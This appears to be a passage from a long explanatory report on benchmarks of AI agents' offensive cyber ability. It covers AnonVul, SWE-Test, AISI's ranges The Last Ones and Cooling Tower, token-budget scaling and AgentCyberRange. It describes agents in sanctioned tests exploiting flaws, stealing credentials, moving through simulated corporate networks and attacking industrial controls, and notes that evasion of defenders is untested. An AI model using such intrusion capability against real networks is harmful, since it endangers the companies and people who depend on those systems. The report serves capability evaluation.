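Selection can also bias the figure downwards. The 51 anonymous successes come from the same experiment the researchers used to choose the flaws, and some were lucky. A second anonymous round would probably have produced fewer successes, making the gain from names look larger. When the researchers repeated ten successful and ten failed attempts, five of the successes became failures and all ten failures failed again. They had deliberately included those five reversals, so half is not a reliable estimate of how many successes were lucky.

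The direction of the effect is better established than its size. With names, 64 attempts changed from failure to success and 17 changed from success to failure, a net gain of 47 successes. One flaw, in the file-sharing program Copyparty, accounts for 10 of those 47. Agents found it in 2 of 12 attempts without the name and in all 12 with it. Without Copyparty, the gain falls to about 16 points.

It is less clear that the gain comes from remembering flaws. Agents drew explicitly on prior knowledge of the software in 31.3% of the attempts with names, and in 24.2% they referred to past or suspected vulnerabilities. In the rest of the 31.3%, they used general knowledge of the product, such as how its interface works. On Copyparty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled a search function before it found the flaw, and a human expert who had read the manual could have done the same. The 31.3% also does not measure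 how many successes were due to memory, because an agent can use knowledge without mentioning it, and what it recalls can mislead it. On Gitea, for example, Kimi K2.6 pursued old, unrelated vulnerabilities and never tested the right one.

Names matter much less in small programs. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) renamed every variable, function and class in 16 simple challenges, and the success rate fell only from 98.0% to 97.3%. An agent can read a short program in full, whereas a name like Graylog also lets it draw on what the model has learned about the product. Heavier rewriting lowered the success rate sharply, to 28.4% when a separate tool scrambled the code. That drop isn't evidence of memorisation, because in nearly all failures across the study the agent used up its token budget.

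### An input that reaches a chosen branch

SWE-Test avoids known flaws in its main tasks. The agent gets a program's source code and has to write an input file that makes the program take a particular branch, a path it follows only under certain conditions. For example, Alder Freight's delivery-note reader might contain a branch that runs only if a note lists more than 500 parcels and has no date. In real software the conditions may be spread across many files, so the agent has to work backwards from the branch to the input.

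*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of finding flaws into three abilities and tests each in a separate mode. The first mode tests understanding of code, and the agent attempts target branches with no information about how its file performs. The second tests correcting mistakes, and the agent attempts the same branches but can ask how close its latest file came. The third tests exploration, and the agent has no set target and tries to run as much new code as possible.

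The researchers found the target branches by running a fuzzer on real programs. Whenever the fuzzer reached a new branch, they recorded the branch and kept the input that reached it. This produced 60 tasks from 16 programs written in C or C++. The saved input is hidden from the agent and proves that the task is possible, but any other file that makes the program take the same branch passes too.

Each task refers to a line in a particular build of a program, and nobody had published an input for that line, so there was no public answer to memorise and a vulnerability advisory would not help. But the programs are public, so a model may already know their code and file formats, and the agents had network access. The researchers have also released the tasks, which later models may see in training. Anyone concerned about this could run a fuzzer on a newer build to collect new branches.

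The best score with feedback was 55.0%, by Qwen3.8-Max running in the Claude Code scaffold. Without feedback it scored 50.0%, which is three tasks fewer. Feedback raised the average score of seven models in that scaffold much more, from 19.3% to 36.4%. Each agent attempted 60 tasks once, so a score of 55% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The comparison included only DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen models, so it doesn't show how well the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could do.

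### Whether reaching a branch counts as finding a flaw

An input has to run the code that contains a flaw to trigger it, but running that code isn't enough. Shi, Lin and colleagues themselves mention a flaw in FFmpeg that an AI agent found in early 2026, after fuzzers had run the faulty line more than five million times without detecting anything wrong.

Researchers who test fuzzers have long argued about a similar substitute, code coverage, which is the share of a program's code that a tool runs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) accepted coverage as a secondary measure but found no fundamental reason why higher coverage should mean more bugs found. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, 2022) compared 10 fuzzers on 24 programs and found a very strong correlation between coverage and bugs found. But rankings by coverage and by bugs found agreed only moderately,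 and the fuzzer with the best coverage could be the worst at finding bugs.

Bugs are rare, so bug counts account for part of that disagreement. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly split sets of test programs in half and compared the rankings of fuzzers on each half. On one of two platforms, coverage on one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bug counts did. On the second platform, coverage and bug counts predicted it about equally well.

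These results support coverage as a measure for fuzzers, but they may not carry over to AI agents. Fuzzers usually rely on the same kinds of automatic checks to notice an error, so they differ mainly in how much code they reach. Agents also differ in whether they recognise a mistake when they read it. In a small direct comparison, SWE-Test's exploration mode gave five models 12 hours each on each of 11 programs, starting from inputs that a fuzzer had built up over 72 hours. Together the models found 13 confirmed bugs. Models with better coverage generally found more bugs, but on CPython, the standard version of Python, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained the most coverage and found none, while Qwen3.8-Max-Preview covered less new code and found two.

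Reaching a branch is therefore a fair test of whether an agent can steer a program, but it doesn't show much about whether the agent would notice a flaw there. It shows least about flaws like Graylog's, where an ordinary request reaches the faulty code and the hard part is recognizing that the program should have refused it.

### Whether recall should count

One defence of ordinary benchmarks is that attackers face named products, so an agent that remembers old flaws is more dangerous than one that doesn't. This is correct for attacks on software that its owner has not updated. Angulo and colleagues allow for this by counting prior access to an answer as contamination only if it lets the model reach the score without using the ability the test claims to measure. CAISI likewise asks what information would be available in the realistic setting that a test imitates. An attacker facing an outdated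 copy of Graylog could look up the advisory, so an agent's memory adds little to what a search engine already offers.

The defence fails when someone uses the score to predict whether an agent will find new flaws, because a new flaw has no advisory to recall. Some real targets also lack a recognisable name. Alder Freight may have paid a local firm to write its customer website, and no model will have read about that program's past flaws. AnonVul's anonymous score is closer to this case, although its applications are disguised public products.

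| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| AnonVul without names | Can the agent find a particular business-logic flaw in an application it doesn't recognise? |
| AnonVul with names | How often does it succeed when it can also use what it knows about the product and its past flaws? |
| SWE-Test with a chosen branch | Can it work out an input that takes a real program to a given point? |
| SWE-Test without a target | Can it reach code that three days of fuzzing missed? |

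None of these matches an attacker who looks for a new flaw in a well-known product. That attacker benefits from knowing how the product works but has no earlier report to remember, so AnonVul's anonymous score may understate how well an agent would do here, and its named score may overstate it. A closer test would give the agent the software's name and use only flaws disclosed after the model's training. Its results would also show how much of the 19.58-point gain came from knowing the product. CyberGym's search for zero-days in current software came close to this, and ranges with no planted path apply the same idea to whole networks.

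## A 32-step corporate attack

AISI built The Last Ones to test whether an agent that already has a foothold in a company's network can complete a 32-step attack. CyberGym, AnonVul and SWE-Test, by contrast, each give an agent one program or application to work on. No model completed all 32 steps until April 2026. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, has only seven steps but proved harder.

### The network and its planted path

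AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a simulated company with about 20 machines in four sections of a network. The agent starts inside this network without credentials and tries to take data from a protected internal database. At Alder Freight, it would start from the web server and try to reach the customer database. The agent has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. It also has to do some reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. It runs in a simple scaffold and has a security tester's usual tools.

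The 32 steps follow a planted path, a route to the objective that the range's designers built in. AISI credits the security company SpecterOps with designing and building its ranges. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* describes scenarios with known completion paths, taken from attacks the company's staff have carried out in clients' networks. Because the designers know a route exists, they can count an agent's steps along it and rule out a secure network as the reason an agent failed. But a planted path also makes the task easier than attacking a network that may have no complete route. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* contrasts The Last Ones with Zero Energy, a later AISI range that has no planted path.

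Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that capture-the-flag challenges usually consist of a few Linux systems that can all connect to one another. A quick scan reveals every target, and there are few false leads. AISI built its ranges from many virtual machines on its own servers so it could use several operating systems and put firewalls between parts of the network.

Ghanem also wanted clues in one part of a network to be useful in another. For example, a document on one machine might describe the layout of a section the agent has not reached yet. Software that generates ranges automatically tends to leave out such connections because it assembles the network from separate pieces, so someone has to design them with the whole attack in mind.

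The agent starts with initial access because there are many ways to get a foothold, and AISI was more interested in what an agent could do with one. A result on The Last Ones therefore can't show whether the agent could have broken in from the internet. It also can't show whether the agent could trick an employee into giving up a password, which Ghanem said AISI's ranges did not test.

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack, an average of just under 40 minutes per step. The range has no active defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off alarms, so the agent can probe machine after machine with no risk of being cut off. Ghanem said in his own talk that an agent's ability to avoid detection was probably the first thing he would want to check, and by that standard the lack of defences is a serious omission.

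A long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. If they had an independent 5% chance of detecting each step, only 19% of 32-step attacks would finish unnoticed. AISI therefore concluded from the first completed attacks only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. The attacks did not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### A range for industrial control

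Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computer equipment that operates physical machinery such as pumps and valves. Security specialists call this equipment operational technology (OT) to distinguish it from the information technology (IT) of an ordinary office. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) gives the attack's length as seven steps.

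Attacking OT may require different skills, because someone who can take over an office computer may not know what a pump controller does or how to change its behavior. Range designers also need a different kind of verifier, because the attacker may aim to change what the equipment does rather than take data. Ghanem suggested that a range could simulate part of the controller and check whether the agent had affected it.

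However, the agent has to get through a section of ordinary IT systems before it reaches the controller, and this greatly affected the results.

### From three completions to six

AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones in April 2026, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. The model completed the attack in three of them and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower.

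Next, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts but also failed to complete Cooling Tower, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 of 10 for The Last Ones, without explaining the change. The difference of one attempt has little effect on any comparison with Mythos Preview.

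The same post reported that AISI had received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. This checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, making it the first model to complete both ranges.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
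| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Both checkpoints have the same name, so a score quoted for "Claude Mythos Preview" is ambiguous unless it specifies the checkpoint. AISI noted that its estimates of the best AI systems' abilities can change noticeably with later versions of one model. With only ten attempts per version, luck could account for some or all of the difference between three completions and six, but the Cooling Tower results are further evidence that the newer version was better.

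Other models have since beaten these results. In a later comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol did best on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI also tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The strongest of these, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026 and got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025.

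### Steps completed and full completions

For The Last Ones, AISI reports the average number of steps an agent completes and the number of attempts in which it completes all 32. Only the average gives credit for partial progress, so an attempt that stops one step short of the database adds nothing to the second score.

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, or 220 steps in total. The three complete attempts account for 96 of these (3 × 32), which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. The failed attempts therefore ended, on average, a little past the halfway point, and the overall average of 22 doesn't describe either group very well.

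An average of 22 could also have come from quite different sets of attempts:

| Ten attempts | Average steps | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| All ten stop after step 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Three finish and seven average about 18 | 22 | 3 |
| Six finish and four average 7 | 22 | 6 |

These agents would pose very different threats to someone defending a network. The agent in the first row is consistent but never reaches the database. The agent in the last row usually reaches it, and when it fails, it fails early.

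By the same arithmetic, most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 in average steps came from its three complete attempts. Opus 4.6 completed about 160 steps in its ten attempts, 60 fewer than Mythos Preview. Each complete attempt was 16 steps above the Opus 4.6 average, so the three together account for 48 of those 60 steps. Mythos Preview's other seven attempts, which were its worst, were together only 12 steps ahead of seven average attempts by Opus 4.6.

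The step score was most useful before April 2026, while no model had completed the attack. A pass-or-fail score would not have distinguished a model that stopped after a few steps from one that usually reached the middle of the network. Ghanem gave this as a reason for marking predetermined points in each task and recording how many an agent reached. Only the researchers benefit from these points. In the data used by *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, agents learned whether they had completed the whole task but got no signals about partial progress.

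Completions matter more for judging whether an agent can reach a particular target, but counting only completions leaves out the serious harm an incomplete attack can do. An intruder who reached Alder Freight's file server but not its customer database might steal or destroy enough to stop the company from operating.

Such a case is easier to judge if you know what the intruder had gained as well as how many steps it had completed. AISI groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Named milestones are easier to interpret than step numbers.

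### Why a step is not a unit of difficulty

An agent that completes 22 of the 32 steps (69%) hasn't necessarily done 69% of the work, because each step adds one to the score whether it requires a routine search or hours of reverse engineering.

Comparing the two ranges gives a rough check on whether steps are equally hard. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 60% of attempts. If its 32 steps were equally difficult and success at each were independent, the model would have to succeed at about 98.4% of steps (0.984^32 ≈ 0.6). At that rate, it should complete the seven-step Cooling Tower attack about 89% of the time, but it did so only 30% of the time. This gap is large even with just ten attempts on each range, probably because Cooling Tower contains at least one step that is much harder than a typical step of The Last Ones.

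Difficulty probably varies within The Last Ones too. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed three of ten attempts, which implies a success rate of about 96.3% per step under the same assumptions. At that rate, the failed attempts would end after about 12 steps on average. They ended after about 18, which suggests that the harder steps come later in the attack, but seven failed attempts are too few to establish this.

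GLM-5.2's progress was also uneven. On average, it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model AISI had tested. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. If each step made the same demands, a generally weaker model would more likely have fallen behind gradually.

The number of steps also depends on where the designers draw the lines between them. In the attack on Alder Freight, the intruder finds a password on the web server, logs in to the wiki and learns the name of the backup account. A designer could count this as one step or as three, and an agent's score for the same work would differ by two. Weak agents will look better if a range divides its easy opening into many small steps than if it divides its difficult ending that way.

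For this reason, an increase from 16 to 22 steps can't be compared directly with an increase from 4 to 10, even though both are six steps. Percentages of steps on different ranges can't be compared either. A related problem appears in *Introducing SOLVE+*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on its research into multi-step attacks. Irregular treats each step as a focused task in one main area of security, and it had to extend its scoring system to cover whole scenarios.

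Step scores are still useful for comparing models on the same range. If one agent regularly gets past a point where another always stops, it can do something there that the other can't, however the designers numbered the steps. The point where the agents diverge is more informative than the number of steps between their scores.

### When one step blocks the rest

On a range with a sequential path, an agent that can't complete one step never attempts the steps after it. Suppose an agent at Alder Freight fails to find the wiki password. It might have been excellent at using the backup account to reach the database, but it never learns that the account exists. Its step score would be the same if it had no idea how to use the account.

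The first Mythos Preview checkpoint got stuck in the IT section of Cooling Tower, before it could attempt to attack the industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking OT. GPT-5.5 got stuck in the same section. A headline saying that both models had failed a test of attacks on industrial control systems would have been accurate, but readers would probably have concluded that the models were bad at attacking industrial equipment, which the test could not show.

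The chance of completing Cooling Tower is the chance of getting through the IT section multiplied by the chance of completing the industrial part from there. If the first chance is zero, so is the product, and an expert in industrial control would get the same result as a complete beginner.

The newer checkpoint's three completions in ten attempts are only limited evidence of how well it handles the industrial part. Its success rate there could be anywhere from 30%, if all ten attempts got through the IT section, to 100%, if only three did. The later success also doesn't prove that the first checkpoint already had the necessary industrial skill, since the model may have improved at both parts in the meantime.

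Researchers may know which step stopped an agent without knowing why. According to AISI, the agent may lack the security skill for that step, or it may be unable to keep up its planning over such a long task. For example, it might be able to use a stolen password but have lost track of where it found one. An agent that lacks the skill should also fail the step when tested on it in isolation, whereas one with a planning problem may fail it only at the end of a long attack.

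Extra computation doesn't always get an agent past the obstacle. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint's average on The Last Ones levelled off before the 100-million-token limit, at a high value but below 32 steps. Some attempts had evidently stopped making progress with tokens left, but the curve doesn't show why.

Researchers can learn more by changing where the agent starts. For example, they could start it at the industrial controller with the access it would have gained from the IT section. SpecterOps offers its scenarios for this use, so a client can test a particular obstacle instead of the full attack. Ghanem described another method, in which a security expert watches the agent and suggests something to try when it gets stuck. If one small hint lets the agent continue, it was closer to success than its score indicated. AISI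 has also used automatic graders to read the records of many attempts and identify where agents commonly get stuck.

These methods test less than the full attack does. An agent that starts halfway through doesn't have to reach that point itself or keep track of a long record of earlier discoveries and dead ends. It might complete each half of the attack separately and still fail to do both in one attempt. Researchers need the partial tests to check for particular skills, and an uninterrupted attempt to find out whether the agent can complete the attack unaided.

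## The same models on short tasks and on ranges

AISI tests the same models on narrow tasks and on ranges, so it can compare their performance on short problems and long attacks. Models that do better on one usually do better on the other, but the size of one model's lead over another can differ between the two. Both sets of results depend on the token budget, the maximum amount of text that a model may read and write in one attempt.

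### Four levels of difficulty

AISI's narrow suite is a set of capture-the-flag challenges. It had 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty when AISI evaluated GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, according to The Decoder. AISI built the advanced tasks with the security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. These tasks cover reverse engineering, exploits for memory errors, attacks on encryption and the analysis of disguised malware.

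Each level corresponds to the experience a person would typically need to complete its tasks. The last column shows how many tasks at each level are in the 70-task subset that AISI uses to compare new models with older ones.

| Level | Typical experience needed | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
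| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Models have moved up these levels quickly. In late 2023 their success rate on apprentice tasks was below 9%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and no model solved an expert task before April 2025. In the GPT-5.5 evaluation, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of its attempts at expert tasks, Claude Mythos Preview in 68.6%, GPT-5.4 in 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 48.6%.

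GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are nearly tied here and did about equally well on The Last Ones. GPT-5.4 succeeded in about half of its attempts at expert tasks but never completed the range. GPT-5.5 scored 19 percentage points higher on the expert tasks and completed the range in two or three attempts out of ten. Such a jump would be expected on a long chain of steps, because the success rates of the steps multiply and a small gain on each becomes a large gain over the whole chain.

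AISI had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview on expert tasks. The fall to 68.6% probably reflects a change in the tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes a suite of 71 tasks and cites the evaluation that produced the 73%, so AISI seems to have added about two dozen tasks before it tested GPT-5.5. The percentages also suggest that the tasks changed. All four of the later scores match whole numbers of successes in 105 attempts (75, 72, 55 and 51), which would fit five attempts at each of 21 expert tasks. The older subset has only 8 expert tasks. Five attempts at each would make 40, and 29 successes would give 72.5%. If this reconstruction is right, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by three successes in 105 attempts.

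A change of checkpoint is a less likely explanation for the gap between 73% and 68.6%. The later comparison lists three completions of The Last Ones for Mythos Preview, the same as the first checkpoint's result, and the newer checkpoint was stronger. The token limit could have contributed. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt for the 73%, but The Decoder doesn't give a limit for the 68.6%.

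### How to fit a time horizon

A success rate of 71.4% doesn't show how long a task a model can handle, so AISI estimates that with a method from METR, described by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a collection of tasks, then estimated the task length at which each AI model succeeds half the time.

Each model attempts the tasks, and the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

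chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and the researchers choose a and b so that the curve fits the model's successes and failures as closely as possible. b determines how sharply the chance of success drops each time t doubles. Suppose that t is in hours, a is 2 and b is 1.

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
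| 30 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 92 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 12% |

A horizon means little without its success rate. This invented model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. If a were 1 and b were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be four hours, but the 80% horizon would be 35 minutes.

AISI now concentrates on the 80% horizon. It estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning the model should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks like AISI's own, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.

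The human times are uncertain. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. If every time were double its true value, every model's horizon would be doubled too, but the trend across models would stay the same. The trend would be wrong if the errors were larger for long tasks than for short ones. AISI has only six tasks that last eight hours or more, and it timed few people on them, so the estimates for the best models are based on the least data.

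### Why the newest models ran off the scale

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, appeared. The horizon would grow to 2.8 times its length in a year at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second.

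Acceleration may not explain all of this difference, because the earlier trend went back to 2023 and the version in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* used expert estimates of task length. The newer figure doesn't depend much on any single model, since leaving one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks since late 2024.

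Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but AISI couldn't tell how much better. To find the length at which a model's success rate drops below 80%, researchers need long tasks that the model often fails. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and it solved the sixth every time when AISI removed the cap. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI couldn't use the suite to measure the models' reliability on longer tasks, and its estimates of the two horizons have very wide margins of error on the upper side.

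These results also show that the tasks that take people longest aren't necessarily the hardest for a model. GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert tasks, yet it could reliably solve the six longest ones if it had enough tokens. If both results come from the same suite, most of its failures must have been on tasks that an expert could finish in less than eight hours.

### Why the ranges have no time horizon

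AISI didn't fit time horizons to its ranges because it had only two ranges when it published these estimates. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed The Last Ones, a 20-hour attack by AISI's estimate, in six of ten attempts. That result gives only one point on the curve, which isn't enough to determine the curve's shape.

Adding Cooling Tower would give a second point but not a reliable curve, because a single unusual obstacle can decide the result on a range. Such peculiarities tend to average out in a suite of dozens of tasks. Six completions in ten on one network don't establish that a model has a 50% horizon of more than 20 hours.

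Researchers could get more data points by splitting a range into pieces. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes results for three of the nine flags in one of AISI's ranges, each tested in isolation. Models found the easiest of the three increasingly often, but their success rates on the other two remained low. A horizon based on such pieces would again describe shorter tasks and leave out the difficulty of connecting them.

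### What a larger token budget changes

AISI's estimates of doubling times come from attempts of at most 2.5 million tokens, while an attempt on a range can use 100 million, or 40 times as many. Without the low cap, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A fixed cap also makes results from different years comparable, but it understates what the models could do with more tokens.

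AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests in which the institute and Irregular gave models larger budgets on some of their private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks could be solved with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. Newer models benefited more than older ones, many of which stopped making progress much earlier.

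In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which is a gain of between five and six points for each of about 4.6 doublings. The first doubling adds 2 million tokens to every attempt, but doubling again from 50 million would add 50 million for roughly the same gain.

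A single attempt is still fairly cheap. The average cost was around $10 at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, and no attempt cost as much as $60. But at that average, five attempts at each of 95 tasks would cost nearly $5,000 per model.

Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose an attempt costs $2 under a low token limit and succeeds 5% of the time, so each success costs $40. A higher limit might raise the cost per attempt to $8 and the success rate to 30%, which would lower the cost per success to $27. If a still higher limit raised the cost per attempt to $15 but the success rate to only 32%, each success would cost $47, because most of the extra tokens would go into attempts that would fail anyway. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success fell and then rose in this way on their harder tasks.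 The limit with the lowest cost per success is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but it doesn't show the most a model can do, and a well-funded attacker may be willing to pay $47.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) explains why a cap affects long tasks most. On 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, the researchers compared the time a person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed, and found that the two rose roughly in proportion. Agents needed thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. There are large exceptions, such as the tasks of eight hours or more that Mythos Preview solved with 2.5 million tokens. But no model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million. On this evidence, ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would all fail, though together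 they would use as much computation as one full attempt on the range.

The token budget affects the horizon as well as the score. For the leading models, the 80% horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

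The larger token budget also made the trend about 60% steeper for models released over the past year, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of eight months under the low cap to five. The figure of 4.7 months thus describes progress under one token limit. It is useful for comparing models with the same resources, but results from larger budgets better indicate what a determined attacker could do.

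In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, all ten models tested on the narrow tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores are best read as minimums. Newer models solved more of the tasks, more consistently and with fewer tokens. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

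Extra tokens made almost no difference on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. METR (2026) argues that a plain score is enough where extra spending hardly changes the result, but that otherwise a measure has to take spending into account.

The scaffold also affects how much an agent can do with a given number of tokens. In 2025, AISI spent two weeks improving a scaffold for one model. The improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the original needed. Two evaluators who both report a limit of 2.5 million tokens may therefore have given their agents very different chances of success.

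### How far open-weight models lag behind

AISI's July 2026 study of open-weight models shows how much the choice of test can matter. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases.

| Open-weight model | Comparison on narrow tasks | Comparison on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier |
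| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

Both open-weight models were further behind on the range. The difference in token caps, 2.5 million on the narrow tasks and 100 million on the range, does not seem to explain this. When AISI repeated the narrow comparison with 50 million tokens and its full suite, which by then had 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed one. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges.

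A lag in months is also less precise than it looks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter on AI research, gives GLM-5.2's lag on the narrow tasks as 4.3 months. But AISI can only match an open-weight model to an existing model, and Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about three months apart. An open-weight model with abilities between the two could get a lag of four months or seven, depending on which it resembled slightly more. GLM-5.2 may fall between them, since it kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first third of The Last Ones.

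The lag isn't a forecast either. GLM-5.2 came out two months after Mythos Preview, but it matched models from before the large improvements of April 2026. AISI says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those improvements.

Comparing models with equal numbers of tokens also leaves out large differences in price. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts would help a lot if V4-Pro's failures were due to chance, but not if it got stuck at the same step every time.

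Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, did better on the range than on a different kind of short task. AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly evaluated the model. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Measured by that completion, it was about three months behind the first closed model to finish the range. But in a set of 41 exploit tasks, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced a single full exploit, while leading US models succeeded on 20, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports.

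## Open ranges and ranges with defenders

AISI has not released The Last Ones, so outside researchers can't rerun it. The range also has no active defender. AgentCyberRange, which the Fudan University team published in June 2026, is open to anyone and includes some defences. Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, has gone further on defence by running AI attackers against AI defenders on the same simulated networks.

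### What AgentCyberRange contains

Liu and colleagues call AgentCyberRange the first open infrastructure with several ranges for measuring how well AI systems can attack on their own. One half consists of 15 real web applications, including the publishing software WordPress, with a total of 110 flaws. Of these, 56 were already public, 18 were zero-days that the researchers had reported to the developers, and the researchers planted the other 36. To plant one in WordPress, they removed a safety check from a function that only administrators can use. The agent doesn't see the source code, so it has to get into the administrators' area and find the function before it can detect the flaw.

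The other half consists of eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. Only 43 are on planted paths, and the other 113 are decoys or ordinary services that lead nowhere. The agent gets only the addresses of the machines that face the outside and has to gain initial access itself, whereas on The Last Ones it starts inside the network. Only a few machines connect each section of a network to the next, so the agent has to take those over to go deeper. Some machines restart from time to time, and an agent that hasn't prepared a way back in loses its access.

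The ranges run entirely in software containers, and Liu and colleagues needed only one Linux server for their experiments, so copying the ranges takes fairly little hardware. But the benchmark leaves out phishing, cloud accounts and Windows domains, which many companies use to manage their staff's accounts.

### How the toolchain runs a test

Liu and colleagues also released CAGE, the software that runs the tests. Scaffolds from different companies take instructions in different forms, so CAGE uses a small adapter for each one to translate the same task and limits into a command the scaffold accepts. A researcher can test a new scaffold by writing one adapter, without changing the rest of CAGE.

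CAGE then builds a fresh copy of the target, waits until it is ready and starts the agent in its own container. It records every exchange between the agent and the model, and notes why the attempt ended. Without that note, a researcher might mistake a broken connection for a failure by the agent. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, for example, 8 of 10 attempts by one model on a commercial range ended early because of lost connections or frozen tools. After each attempt, CAGE clears the target so that nothing one agent leaves behind can help the next.

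The verifier tests for the effects of an attack rather than relying on the agent's claims of success. It checks what the agent's demonstration does to the running web application, and on the networks it regularly checks for the marker files the agent has to leave on captured machines.

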